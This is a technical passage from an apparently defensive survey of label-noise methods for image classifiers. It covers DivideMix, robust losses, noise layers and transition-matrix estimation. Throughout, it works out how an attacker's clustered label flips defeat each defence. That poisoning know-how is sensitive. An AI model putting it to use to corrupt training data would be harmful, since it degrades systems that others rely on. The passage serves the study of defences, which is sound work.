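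SelectMix needs predictions that are more accurate than the labels they replace. Its predictions would probably be more accurate under the scattered attack, since 80% of similar dogs have the right label. Under the clustered attack, splitting the data doesn't help, because every part contains the same mixture. With five parts, the network that checks each part has trained on the other four, which contain about 800 flipped labels and 160 correct ones from the targeted group. These networks will tend to predict "cat", so SelectMix will tend to treat the flipped labels as reliable and flag the 200 correctly labelled dogs, which it then blends with cats.

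Liu and colleagues prove that SelectMix has a lower expected loss than mixup even when the error rate varies from input to input. But the proof assumes that the partner's label is correct, which a clustered attack can make false. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) has a related weakness. It sets the blending proportions by how reliable each example appears and reduces the gradient when both appear unreliable, so flipped labels that appear reliable keep their influence.

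### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

The repair method of Paudice and colleagues gives an example the label that enough of its nearest neighbours share. Its two settings are the number of neighbours, k, and the threshold, the share of them that must agree. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

Paudice and colleagues reasoned that a strong attacker would flip labels far from the boundary between the classes, where flips do the most damage but also stand out from their neighbours. They tested the method against an attack that added flips one at a time, trying every remaining label and keeping the flip that most increased the classifier's loss on separate data. A low threshold and a large k gave the best protection against heavy attacks. Both slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, probably because the method also changes correct labels where the classes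 overlap.

The method works only when most of an image's neighbours are correctly labelled. Suppose k is 10 and an image's neighbours all belong to its true class. In the scattered attack, about 97% of dogs would have at least six correctly labelled neighbours, so the method would repair nearly all the flips. In the clustered attack, about 98% of the targeted group would have at least six neighbours labelled "cat", so the method would leave nearly all the flips in place and change nearly all of the 200 correct labels to "cat". Paudice and colleagues left attacks in which the flips support one another to future work.

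### DivideMix and pseudo-labels

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) combined loss-based selection with semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data.

1. Two networks with different random starting parameters train on all the labels for ten passes over the data. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so at this stage the wrong labels should have higher losses.
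2. For each network, the method fits two bell curves to the losses of all the training examples. It then computes the probability w that an example belongs to the curve with the lower average loss.
3. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels. The others lose their labels, but their images stay in the training set.
4. The networks exchange these divisions, so that neither trains on its own selection and reinforces its own mistakes.
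5. Each labelled example gets the target w·y + (1 − w)·p, where y is the recorded label and p is the network's prediction. Each unlabelled image gets a pseudo-label, which is the average prediction of both networks over several altered copies of the image. The method then sharpens the targets by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, so that 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.
6. The networks train on mixup blends of all these examples, and the method divides the data again before the next pass.

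DivideMix keeps all the images but, as Li and colleagues write, discards labels that are likely to be wrong. If it rejects a correct label, the network can still learn from the image, which it couldn't do if the example were deleted. If it accepts a flipped label, that label makes up at least half of the training target, because its weight w is at least 0.5.

The method greatly improved accuracy when the errors were random. When Li and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, its final accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 82.7% for ordinary training. With 80% replaced, the figures were 92.9% and 26.1%. Errors between similar classes were harder to handle. When 40% of the labels in certain classes were wrong in this way, the networks learned the errors so quickly that most losses were close to zero before the method first divided the examples. Li and colleagues had to penalise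 confident predictions during the first ten passes to separate the correctly labelled examples from the mislabelled ones.

An attacker can deliberately choose wrong labels that are easy to learn. If the networks have learned the label frequencies among similar images by the end of step 1, a flip in the scattered attack would have a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and a correct dog label would have a loss of about 0.2, so DivideMix would tell them apart. In the clustered attack, a flip in the targeted group would have a loss of about 0.2 and a correct label would have a loss of about 1.8. DivideMix would keep the 1,000 flips, discard the 200 correct labels and probably give those dogs the pseudo-label "cat". *BadLabel* (2023) tests label-noise methods against wrong labels designed to defeat such methods.

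Newer methods have improved the selection, partly by using features that don't depend on the labels. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds each image's nearest neighbours with DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels. When an image has a low loss, XMix also accepts the labels of neighbours that agree with it. It bases pseudo-labels on predictions for the neighbours, counting those with accepted labels twice. XMix builds on ProMix, a successor to DivideMix. It reached 97.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced at random and 95.9% with 90% replaced. DivideMix scored 96.1% and 76.0% in the same comparison.

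Better features do not correct a wrong local majority, and they may make flipped labels in a tight group more likely to confirm one another. XMix also estimates the noise rate from how often neighbours share a recorded label, and uses the estimate to set its selection thresholds. Among all 5,000 dogs, neighbours' labels would match about 68% of the time in the scattered attack and 93% of the time in the clustered one. XMix would therefore estimate much less noise in the clustered attack, although both attacks flip the same number of labels.

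*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) smooths the labels it classifies as clean and spreads many of its pseudo-labels over several likely classes. Spreading a pseudo-label limits the damage if it is wrong, but this only helps with images whose recorded labels the method has already rejected.

Selecting by loss can also favour one class over the rest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, tested CIFAR-10 with 60% input-dependent noise, which gave 27,634 images the same label. After the initial training, most of the images with the lowest losses had that label, so a simple selection rule mainly accepted images from that class. Their method sets a quota for each class and gives neglected classes a larger share. A quota does little against an attacker who swaps 500 dog labels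 with 500 cat labels, because the class sizes do not change. Within each class, the method still accepts the labels with the lowest losses, and these will include the swapped labels if the images in each swapped set are very similar to one another.

The standard tests of these selection methods start at 20% noise, ten times the rate in the running example. At 2%, the images with high loss could include more correctly labelled photographs that are hard to classify than photographs with flipped labels. If 5% of the correctly labelled images were that hard, there would be 2,450 of them, and most of the labels that DivideMix discarded would be correct even if it caught all 1,000 flipped labels.

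## Choosing a loss function that limits wrong labels

Under cross-entropy, the 1,000 flipped labels in the running example can push a confident network about twice as hard as the 49,000 correct ones. A robust loss can reverse this without anyone having to decide which labels are wrong. The simplest is the mean absolute error (MAE). If the network gives the labelled class a probability of p, the MAE is

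1 − p

up to a constant factor. It never exceeds 1, however strongly the network disagrees with the label, whereas the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, has no upper limit.

### Symmetric losses and random errors

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proved that symmetric losses tolerate random label errors. A loss is symmetric if its values, summed over all K labels, give the same constant for every prediction. Mean absolute error (MAE), scaled to equal one minus the probability the network gives the label, is symmetric because the probabilities sum to one, so the K losses always sum to K − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum grows without limit as the network becomes more confident.

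For one image with true class y, let L(k) be the loss if the recorded label were k. Under symmetric noise at rate η, the expected loss is

(1 − η) · L(y) + η/(K − 1) · [sum of L(k) over the wrong classes]

With a symmetric loss, the sum in brackets equals C − L(y). Substituting this and averaging over all images gives

noisy risk = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · clean risk + ηC/(K − 1)

where the noisy risk is the average loss on recorded labels and the clean risk is the average loss on true labels. The last term is the same for every network, and the factor in front of the clean risk is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. The network with the lowest noisy risk therefore also has the lowest clean risk. For MAE with ten classes and 2% noise, the noisy risk is 0.978 times the clean risk plus 0.02. At 80% noise the factor is only 0.11, so the best network is still the same but harder to identify from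 limited data. The defender doesn't need to know the noise rate, unlike with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues or corrections based on a transition matrix.

Other random errors require stronger conditions. If the error rate varies between images but all wrong classes remain equally likely, Ghosh and colleagues require every image's error rate to be below (K − 1)/K and some network to achieve zero clean risk. If the lowest achievable clean risk is ρ > 0, they prove only that training on noisy labels gives a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest error rate of any image. For class-conditional noise, they again require that zero clean risk is achievable, and also that images of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one.

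The proof breaks down at its first step if an attacker chooses the flips. That step averages over all the wrong labels, with the same weights for every image. An attacker instead gives each chosen image one particular wrong label, so the losses no longer add up to C. In the clustered attack, 1,000 of 1,200 similar dogs have the label "cat". If the network cannot tell these dogs apart and gives them all a probability c for cat and 1 − c for dog, their total loss under MAE is

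1,000 · (1 − c) + 200 · c = 1,000 − 800c

which is lowest at c = 1. MAE therefore makes the network certain that these dogs are cats, while cross-entropy would settle at 0.83, the share of "cat" labels. In the scattered attack, 4,000 of the 5,000 dogs keep their labels, and the same calculation makes the network certain that they are all dogs.

Training with mean absolute error (MAE) pushes a network to predict the most common label among similar examples with full confidence, even if an attacker made that label the most common. Olmin and Lindsten proved that minimising a symmetric loss, such as MAE, does not guarantee calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match how often the network is right. A defender who uses such a loss cannot rely on low confidence as a warning of conflicting labels.

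### What a bounded loss guarantees against an attacker

A weaker guarantee holds for any flips at all, provided that the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum M. Let R(h) be the average loss of a network h on the training images with their correct labels, and R̃(h) its average loss with the recorded labels. The two differ only on the flipped images, which make up at most a share η of the data, and by at most M on each. So for every network,

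|R̃(h) − R(h)| ≤ ηM

Let h̃ be the network with the lowest loss on the recorded labels and h* the one with the lowest loss on the correct labels. Then

R(h̃) ≤ R̃(h̃) + ηM ≤ R̃(h*) + ηM ≤ R(h*) + 2ηM

The middle step holds because h̃ minimises the loss on the recorded labels, and the other two follow from the inequality above. An attacker can therefore raise the clean training loss of the best-fitting network by at most 2ηM.

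For MAE, M is 1, so the limit in the running example is 0.04. The earlier example of 2,000 ambiguous animals, with 1,000 labels of each kind, reaches this limit. A network that calls them all dogs has the same training loss as one that calls them all cats, and the wrong choice adds 2,000/50,000, or 0.04, to the clean loss. Cross-entropy has no such limit, because the loss on a single flipped label keeps growing as the probability the network gives that label shrinks. At a probability of one in a billion, the loss is about 21.

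The bound on the loss also limits the number of errors. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the image's MAE is at least 0.5. If some network could fit all the correct labels perfectly, the network that minimises MAE would misclassify at most 4,000 training images (8%).

This guarantee limits an average, so it does not protect a subgroup. If the network misclassified all 1,200 dogs in the clustered attack, its average loss would rise by only 0.024, well within the limit. The guarantee also covers only the training images. A network that has memorised all 50,000 recorded labels has zero loss on them, which is the lowest possible, and a clean training loss of 0.02. It satisfies the guarantee even if it performs badly on new images.

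The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which it rarely does. For any other network, the defender can bound the loss on the correct labels by adding ηM to the loss measured on the recorded labels. If the measured loss is 0.05 under MAE, the loss on the correct labels is at most 0.07.

In practice, much of MAE's robustness seems to come from imperfect training. Olmin and Lindsten trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with 30% or 50% symmetric noise. MAE kept test accuracy high when training started from random parameters, but networks still overfitted if they had already memorised the noisy labels under cross-entropy before training with MAE. These networks had a lower training loss than the apparently robust ones, so the latter had not reached the minimum that the theory describes. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss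 Functions*, also found that MAE eventually memorised noisy digit labels if training continued long enough at a constant learning rate.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is a compromise between MAE and cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q

The defender picks q between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the loss is MAE, and as q approaches 0 it approaches −ln p.

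The loss changes with p at the rate −p^(q−1), and p changes with the labelled class's score at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the size of the gradient, or the label's pull on that score:

p^q · (1 − p)

Generalised cross-entropy multiplies the pull under cross-entropy, 1 − p, by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. At q = 0.7, this weight is about 0.04 for a label with a probability of 0.01, and 0.93 for one with a probability of 0.9. The pull of the truck relabelled as a deer, with a probability of 0.001, falls from 0.999 to 0.008, while a correct label with a probability of 0.99 keeps almost all of its pull of 0.01. If every flipped label had a probability of 0.001 and every correct label 0.99, the 49,000 correct labels would have a total pull of 487 and the flipped labels 8, compared with 490 and 999 under cross-entropy.

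The table compares four values of q. The two middle columns assume that an untrained network gives every class the same probability. The last column repeats the calculation that gave 8% for MAE. Since the loss is at most 1/q, and at least (1 − 2^(−q))/q for a misclassified image, the limit is 2η/(1 − 2^(−q)).

| q | Pull of a label with probability 0.001 | Pull at the start, 10 classes | Pull at the start, 100 classes | Limit on misclassified training images at 2% flips |
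|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.008 | 0.18 | 0.039 | 10% |
| 1 (MAE) | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 8% |

A larger q gives a stronger guarantee on average but doesn't protect a targeted group. If the network gives the same output for every member of a group, the loss is lowest when the odds between two labels equal their ratio in the data raised to the power 1/(1 − q). At q = 0.7, the scattered attack's four "dog" labels for every "cat" label become odds of about 100 to 1 for dog, but the clustered attack's five "cat" labels for every "dog" label become odds of more than 200 to 1 for cat. The weighting even helps the attacker once the network has started to learn the flipped labels. If the network gives the targeted dogs a probability of 0.83 for cat, the gradient from each flipped label is 88% of what it would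 be under cross-entropy, while the gradient from each of the 200 correct labels is only 29%.

### Why bounded losses underfit

An untrained network gives every label a low probability, so a loss that gives less weight to improbable labels also gives less weight to the correct ones. With 100 classes, the gradient under MAE at the start of training is a hundredth of the gradient under cross-entropy. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate, and a network trained with MAE may still have learned little when the rate approaches zero.

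Ou and Zhang showed this with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, MAE reached a test accuracy of 91.9%, close to the 93.0% of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 9.9%, compared with 71.0% for cross-entropy. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images was 10.3%, so the network had failed to learn most of the training data. The same network reached nearly 100% on those images with cross-entropy, so it was large enough for the task.

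Ou and Zhang then adjusted the weighting for the number of classes. They measure how well a network has learned an example by its margin, roughly the gap between the score of the labelled class and the scores of the others. At the start of training, the average margin becomes more negative as the number of classes grows. They divided each margin by the size of this starting average and multiplied it by a constant before computing the example's weight. On CIFAR-100, the change raised the accuracy of MAE from 3.7% to 71.0% with clean labels and from 1.3% to 60.6% with 40% symmetric noise. On 400 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with real labelling errors, it raised accuracy from 0.3% to 71.9%, compared with 70.2% for cross-entropy.

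Ou and Zhang also measured how much weight correct and wrong labels received during training on CIFAR-10. Under symmetric noise, MAE gave correct labels 3.2 to 3.6 times the average weight of wrong ones, while cross-entropy gave them 0.4 to 0.8 times. MAE's ratio fell to 1.3 with human annotators' mistakes and to 1.0 with class-conditional noise. Like DivideMix, robust losses therefore depend on the network learning correct labels before wrong ones, which a clustered attack can prevent.

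### Combining losses

Another way to avoid underfitting is to add a loss that trains the network quickly. Symmetric cross-entropy combines cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction and is a multiple of MAE. If MAE makes up a share q of the loss, a label with predicted probability p has a pull of (1 − q + qp)(1 − p), so even a label with a probability near zero keeps a pull of about 1 − q. Despite its name, this loss is neither symmetric in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues nor bounded, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker.

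Active-passive losses resist wrong labels and still fit the data well. Dividing any positive loss by the sum of its values over all possible labels makes it symmetric, because the resulting values always sum to one. However, cross-entropy normalised this way also underfits. An active-passive loss therefore adds a normalised active loss, which only raises the probability of the labelled class, to a passive loss, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the others. In Ou and Zhang's tests on clean CIFAR-100 labels, normalised cross-entropy reached 29.7% accuracy and mean absolute error (MAE) reached 9.9%, but the two combined reached 68.3%.

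Ou and Zhang doubt the usual explanation for this success, because MAE can count as active or passive depending on how its formula is written. They point out instead that normalised cross-entropy has its strongest influence on training at the start and fades quickly, while MAE's influence starts small and peaks later.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Negative Loss*, noticed that the passive part of existing combinations was always a multiple of MAE, which trains slowly. They replaced it with a loss made by flipping an active loss such as cross-entropy vertically, applying it to the classes other than the labelled one and normalising the result. Because label errors that favour some classes leave the dataset unbalanced, they also added a term that encourages the network to predict all classes equally often. This term does little against an attacker who swaps equal numbers of labels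 between two classes, since the swap leaves the number of labels in each class unchanged.

*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) relaxes the symmetry condition. Suppose each possible label has a weight, such as its frequency among similar images, and one label outweighs every other. The paper calls a loss asymmetric if the weighted sum of its values for all the labels is lowest when the network gives the label with the most weight a probability of 1. Symmetric losses with this property are a special case. An asymmetric loss tolerates random errors as long as the correct label remains more common than each wrong one for every input, but the clustered attack violates this condition. These losses can also be hard to tune. Ou and Zhang found that a network trained with one of them, the asymmetric unhinged loss, scored 59.6% on clean CIFAR-100 labels with good settings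 and 8.7% with poor ones.

### Clipping the scores

A defender can also keep cross-entropy and limit the scores that go into it. Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, proposed LogitClip, which measures the length of the vector of class scores and shrinks the vector if its length exceeds a threshold τ. All the scores shrink in proportion, so the predicted class stays the same. (Gradient clipping, by contrast, limits the update to the parameters.) If each clipped score lies between −τ and τ, the loss lies between

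ln(1 + (K − 1) · e^(−2τ)) and ln(1 + (K − 1) · e^(2τ))

With ten classes and τ = 2, these limits are 0.15 and 6.2. The argument for bounded losses now applies to cross-entropy, with their difference, about 6.05, in place of M. But with 2% of labels flipped, it guarantees only that the best-fitting network misclassifies at most about 40% of the training images, compared with 8% for MAE. A smaller τ narrows the range but limits the network's confidence. At τ = 1, the network can give a correct label a probability of at most 0.45. Wei and colleagues found that too small a threshold causes underfitting even on clean labels.

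In their tests on CIFAR-10, clipping raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 86.7% to 91.6% with 20% symmetric noise, and from 68.3% to 86.7% with 40% input-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, it raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.6%. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, found that clipping raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, and lowered it by 2 points with 40% noise. They used a different network, so the method may need careful tuning for each architecture.

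### Building symmetric losses from ordinary ones

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, found a way to make any loss symmetric by subtraction:

symmetrised loss = L(y) − (1/K) · [sum of L(k) over all K classes]

Cross-entropy is the negative score of the labelled class plus a term that is the same for every label. Subtracting the average cross-entropy over all labels removes that term and leaves the average score of all classes minus the score of the labelled class. This is called the multi-class unhinged loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, up to scaling and an added constant, it is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and does not increase when the labelled class's score rises.

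With ten classes, every label pulls on its own score with a force of 0.9 under the unhinged loss, regardless of the network's prediction. In the running example, the correct labels would exert a total force of 44,100 and the flipped labels 900. MAE weakens the pull of labels to which the network gives a low probability, whereas the unhinged loss is robust because it keeps reinforcing labels the network has already learned. However, a network could lower the unhinged loss indefinitely by making its scores larger. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each score vector, usually to a length of 1. This limits the range of the loss, and the earlier calculation then gives an upper bound of 24% on the share of training images misclassified when 2% of labels are flipped.

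The α-MAE loss mixes the unhinged loss with MAE. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy and 16.7% for MAE. With 40% symmetric noise, it reached 65.9%, compared with 47.8% for cross-entropy. With 40% class-conditional noise, the results depended on the learning rate schedule. α-MAE scored 42.0% to cross-entropy's 45.5% when the rate fell gradually, but 65.0% to 49.1% when the rate stayed constant for the first 95% of training. Changing the schedule moved α-MAE's accuracy by 23 points, while the two losses differed by only 3.5 points under gradual decay, so defenders should tune the loss and the schedule together.

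Hu and Ma build losses from single-variable functions in two ways. Their "target separation" takes the labelled class's loss and subtracts a multiple of the other classes' summed losses. When that multiple is 1/(K − 1), the result is K/(K − 1) times the symmetrised loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues. "Binary reduction" compares the labelled class with each other class in turn, using the probability that the network would give the labelled class if those two were the only options. Hu and Ma suspected that memorising a wrong label also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes, and designed these comparisons to penalise that. Their loss BEF combines the two, and in their tests a balanced combination worked better than either alone.

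The table shows their test accuracy results (%) for BEF and several earlier losses. Annotators got about 40% of the human labels wrong.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 10% class-conditional | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, human labels | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.9 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 40.0 |
| Cross-entropy with LogitClip | 87.4 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 37.9 |
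| Generalised cross-entropy | 88.3 | 82.3 | 75.3 | 64.6 | 57.5 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 89.5 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 38.8 |
| Active-passive | 90.2 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 58.1 |
| Active-negative | 90.8 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 70.4 | 61.8 |
| BEF | 90.9 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 64.6 |

The condition in the table closest to the running example's error rate is 10% class-conditional noise, where the last three losses are within a point of one another. The differences are also small on Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, where BEF scored 70.0%, generalised cross-entropy 69.1% and cross-entropy 68.0%. All these errors were random or accidental, so the experiments don't show which loss best withstands label flips chosen by an attacker. The bounded losses at least have a guarantee against such flips.

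### Setting q without clean labels

The best setting depends on the data and the rest of the training procedure. For a symmetrised version of generalised cross-entropy, Lemire Paquin and colleagues selected q = 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on WebVision. On CIFAR-100, they selected 0.65 with one learning-rate schedule and 0.35 with another. They tuned the CIFAR settings at 80% symmetric noise and reused them at lower noise rates. Settings chosen this way may not suit a defender who expects 2% of labels to be wrong.

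If label errors are random, a defender can choose q by measuring accuracy on the recorded labels of held-out training data. Given enough data, the network that agrees with the most recorded labels is also the most accurate, as long as symmetric noise stays below (K − 1)/K. Angluin and Laird's proof for two classes uses the same reasoning. Wei and colleagues tuned LogitClip this way on 5,000 noisy examples. At around 90% accuracy, a set of that size gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

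An attacker can corrupt this test as well. If the defender holds back a random tenth of the data, it will contain about 120 of the dogs in the clustered attack, 100 of them labelled "cat". A network that calls them all cats would score 1.6 points higher on the held-out labels than one that calls them all dogs, although its true accuracy on the held-out images would be 2.4 points lower. The defender should therefore compare networks trained with different values of q and check by hand the held-out images on which they disagree. If one network had learned the flips and another had not, these images would include the targeted dogs.

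When q is too high, accuracy is low on both the training and held-out images, as it was for MAE on CIFAR-100. At a fixed q, accuracy can drop sharply as the noise increases. In tests by Wei and colleagues, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise but only 9.1% with 50%.

When q is too low, the network memorises wrong labels. Held-out accuracy rises quickly and then falls, while agreement with the training labels keeps rising. With 2% random flips, a network that classified every training image correctly would agree with 98% of the training labels. If agreement reaches 99.9%, the network must have reproduced at least 950 of the 1,000 flipped labels. A network that had learned the clustered attack would agree with up to 99.6% of the training labels, but its held-out accuracy wouldn't fall, because the held-out dogs have the same wrong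 labels.

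## Choosing an architecture and modelling label errors inside it

Robust losses work with any network. A defender who can also change the network can add a layer that models the label errors, or restrict what the network can learn. The added layer helps only if the errors follow a pattern it can represent, and restricting the network helps only against errors that are harder to fit than the correct labels.

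### The noise layer

Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, added one layer to the end of an image classifier. The classifier first computes a probability pᵢ for each true class i. The extra layer holds a transition matrix T, with true classes as rows and recorded labels as columns, and uses it to predict the recorded label:

P(recorded label is j) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ · pᵢ

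Training compares this prediction with the recorded label and adjusts the classifier through the noise layer. After training, the defender removes the layer and uses the probabilities pᵢ directly. If T is correct and invertible, and there is enough data, the classifier can match the recorded labels only by predicting the true classes.

The defender rarely knows T, and learning it together with the classifier has no unique solution. Suppose 20% of dogs have the label "cat". The classifier could classify every dog as a dog while T accounts for the wrong labels. It could also give each dog a probability of 0.2 for cat while T stays at the identity matrix, which represents no label errors. Both fit the recorded labels equally well, but only the first gives the right answer after the layer is removed.

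Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore kept T at the identity for the first few passes over the data and then trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large entries that pushes T away from the identity. They proved, under strong assumptions, that the correct T has the smallest diagonal sum of all the matrices that fit. In the example, the dog and cat entries on the diagonal sum to 1.8 for the correct matrix and 2 for the identity. But too much weight decay makes T exaggerate the errors, and the defender can't tune the weight decay without clean labels.

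On about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network tolerated up to 30% wrong labels, and adding the noise layer raised this to 70%. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that a learned matrix T worked as well as the true one. They had generated the errors at random from a fixed matrix, which is the process the layer is designed to model.

### Forward and backward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, separated the two tasks. They first estimate T, then hold it fixed and train the classifier with a corrected loss. Their forward correction replaces the usual loss for a recorded label j with

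−ln( Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ · pᵢ )

This is the cross-entropy loss at the output of a noise layer with a fixed matrix. The calculation is the same, although *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* puts noise layers and loss correction in different families.

In the scattered attack, 20% of dogs have the label "cat" and all cats keep their labels. Restricted to these two classes, the matrix is

| True class | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
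|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the network gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.99 for dog and 0.01 for cat. Multiplying these by T gives a probability of 0.792 for the label "dog" and 0.208 for the label "cat". The loss for a "cat" label is then −ln 0.208, or 1.6, compared with 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy. The size of its gradient on the dog score falls from 0.99 to 0.038, while that of a "dog" label is still 0.01. There are four "dog" labels for every "cat" label, so together they raise the dog score with a gradient of 0.040 while the "cat" label lowers it with 0.038, and the network stays confident that the animal is a dog.

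Backward correction extends the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues to many classes. It multiplies the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. Here, a "cat" label keeps its ordinary loss, and a "dog" label costs

1.25 · loss(dog) − 0.25 · loss(cat)

For the same photograph, that comes to −1.14 for a "dog" label and 4.6 for a "cat" label. As with two classes, the average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label, which is 0.01 here.

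The negative value makes the loss for a "dog" label keep falling as the network becomes more confident, so a network that has memorised which dogs have which label can lower its total loss without limit. *SIGUA* (2018) links these negative losses to overfitting in flexible networks. Forward correction avoids the problem because its loss is never negative.

The table gives test accuracy (%) for a 32-layer network that Patrini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the errors affect only five classes. For example, they change truck labels to automobile and swap cat and dog labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of one percentage point mean little.

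| Method | No added errors | 20% symmetric | 20% within five classes | 60% within five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 53.6 |
| Forward, true T | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Forward, estimated T | 90.5 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| Backward, true T | 90.1 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| Backward, estimated T | 90.8 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 66.7 |

A robust loss cannot achieve the kind of result in the last column, where most trucks have the label "automobile" yet forward correction with the true matrix loses only 3.6 points compared with clean labels. The true matrix provides outside information about how classes were mislabelled, so the model can learn the correct class even when most of its labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100 with the same 60% error rate, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix but only 15.9% with an estimated one, slightly below uncorrected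 training.

At low error rates, the benefit is small. On Clothing1M, where Patrini and colleagues computed T from 50,000 images that had both original and corrected labels, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training the corrected network further on those 50,000 clean labels raised it to 80.4%, so the clean labels improved accuracy far more when used for training than when used to compute T.

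Both corrections guarantee that, with unlimited data and the true T, the network that best fits the recorded labels is also the best on the true labels. This guarantee holds only for class-conditional random noise. Forward correction gives a weaker guarantee against label flips chosen by an attacker if T has no zeros, because its loss is then bounded. For example, if the defender assumes 2% symmetric noise, the smallest entry of T is 0.02/9, so the loss can't exceed 6.1. By the argument for bounded losses, the network that best fits the recorded labels then misclassifies at most 35% of the training images, if some network could fit the correct labels perfectly. The corresponding limit for mean absolute error (MAE) was 8%. Backward correction has no such limit, because its loss is unbounded.

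### Estimating the transition matrix

Patrini and colleagues estimate T from "perfect examples", now usually called anchor points, which are images that certainly belong to their class. If an image is certainly a dog, the probabilities of its possible recorded labels are exactly the dog row of T. They train an ordinary network on the recorded labels, find the image with the highest predicted probability for each class and copy that image's ten predicted probabilities into the class's row of T. To avoid relying on an extreme case, they usually take an image at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead.

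The estimate then depends entirely on the network's probabilities for ten images, and deep networks are often overconfident. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods intended to reduce this dependence. T-revision estimates the matrix from approximate anchor points, then adds a correction and trains it together with the classifier. Dual-T splits the matrix into two factors that are easier to estimate.

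*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, September 2026) uses a group of images for each class in place of the single image. The method splits the data in half and, for each class, trains a classifier on the first half to separate images with that label from all others. On the second half, it accepts the images with the highest scores, choosing the cut-off so that the largest possible share of them have that label, subject to a minimum group size. The frequencies of the ten labels in the accepted group become the estimates for that class, so the method doesn't need accurate probabilities for any one image.

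They derived what they describe as the first error bounds for estimating T from a finite dataset. For each class, with probability 1 − δ, every estimated entry is within

C · (R + E) + √( 2 ln(K/δ) / m )

of the true value. Here, K is the number of classes and m the number of accepted images. R is the smallest share of images from other classes that any accepted group of the required size could contain, and E measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. C grows as it becomes harder to tell the class apart by its recorded labels.

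The bound requires each example to be an independent draw, with errors that depend only on the true class. Each class must also receive its own label more often than any other class does. The bound doesn't require anchor points, but it is useful only if R is small.

These guarantees are too loose for an error rate of 2%. De Juan and colleagues set the minimum group size in their experiments to 1/200 of the dataset, which would be 250 images for CIFAR-10. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the last term alone is then 0.21. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 106,000 accepted images per class. In practice, the estimates were much better than the anchor-point method's and kept improving with more data, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

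### One matrix, two very different error rates

A single matrix can't represent label flips that depend on anything other than the true class, so forward correction shares the weakness of the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues. If an attacker relabels 1,000 similar dogs, perhaps all of one breed, as cats, the error rate is 20% over the class of 5,000 dogs but 100% within that group.

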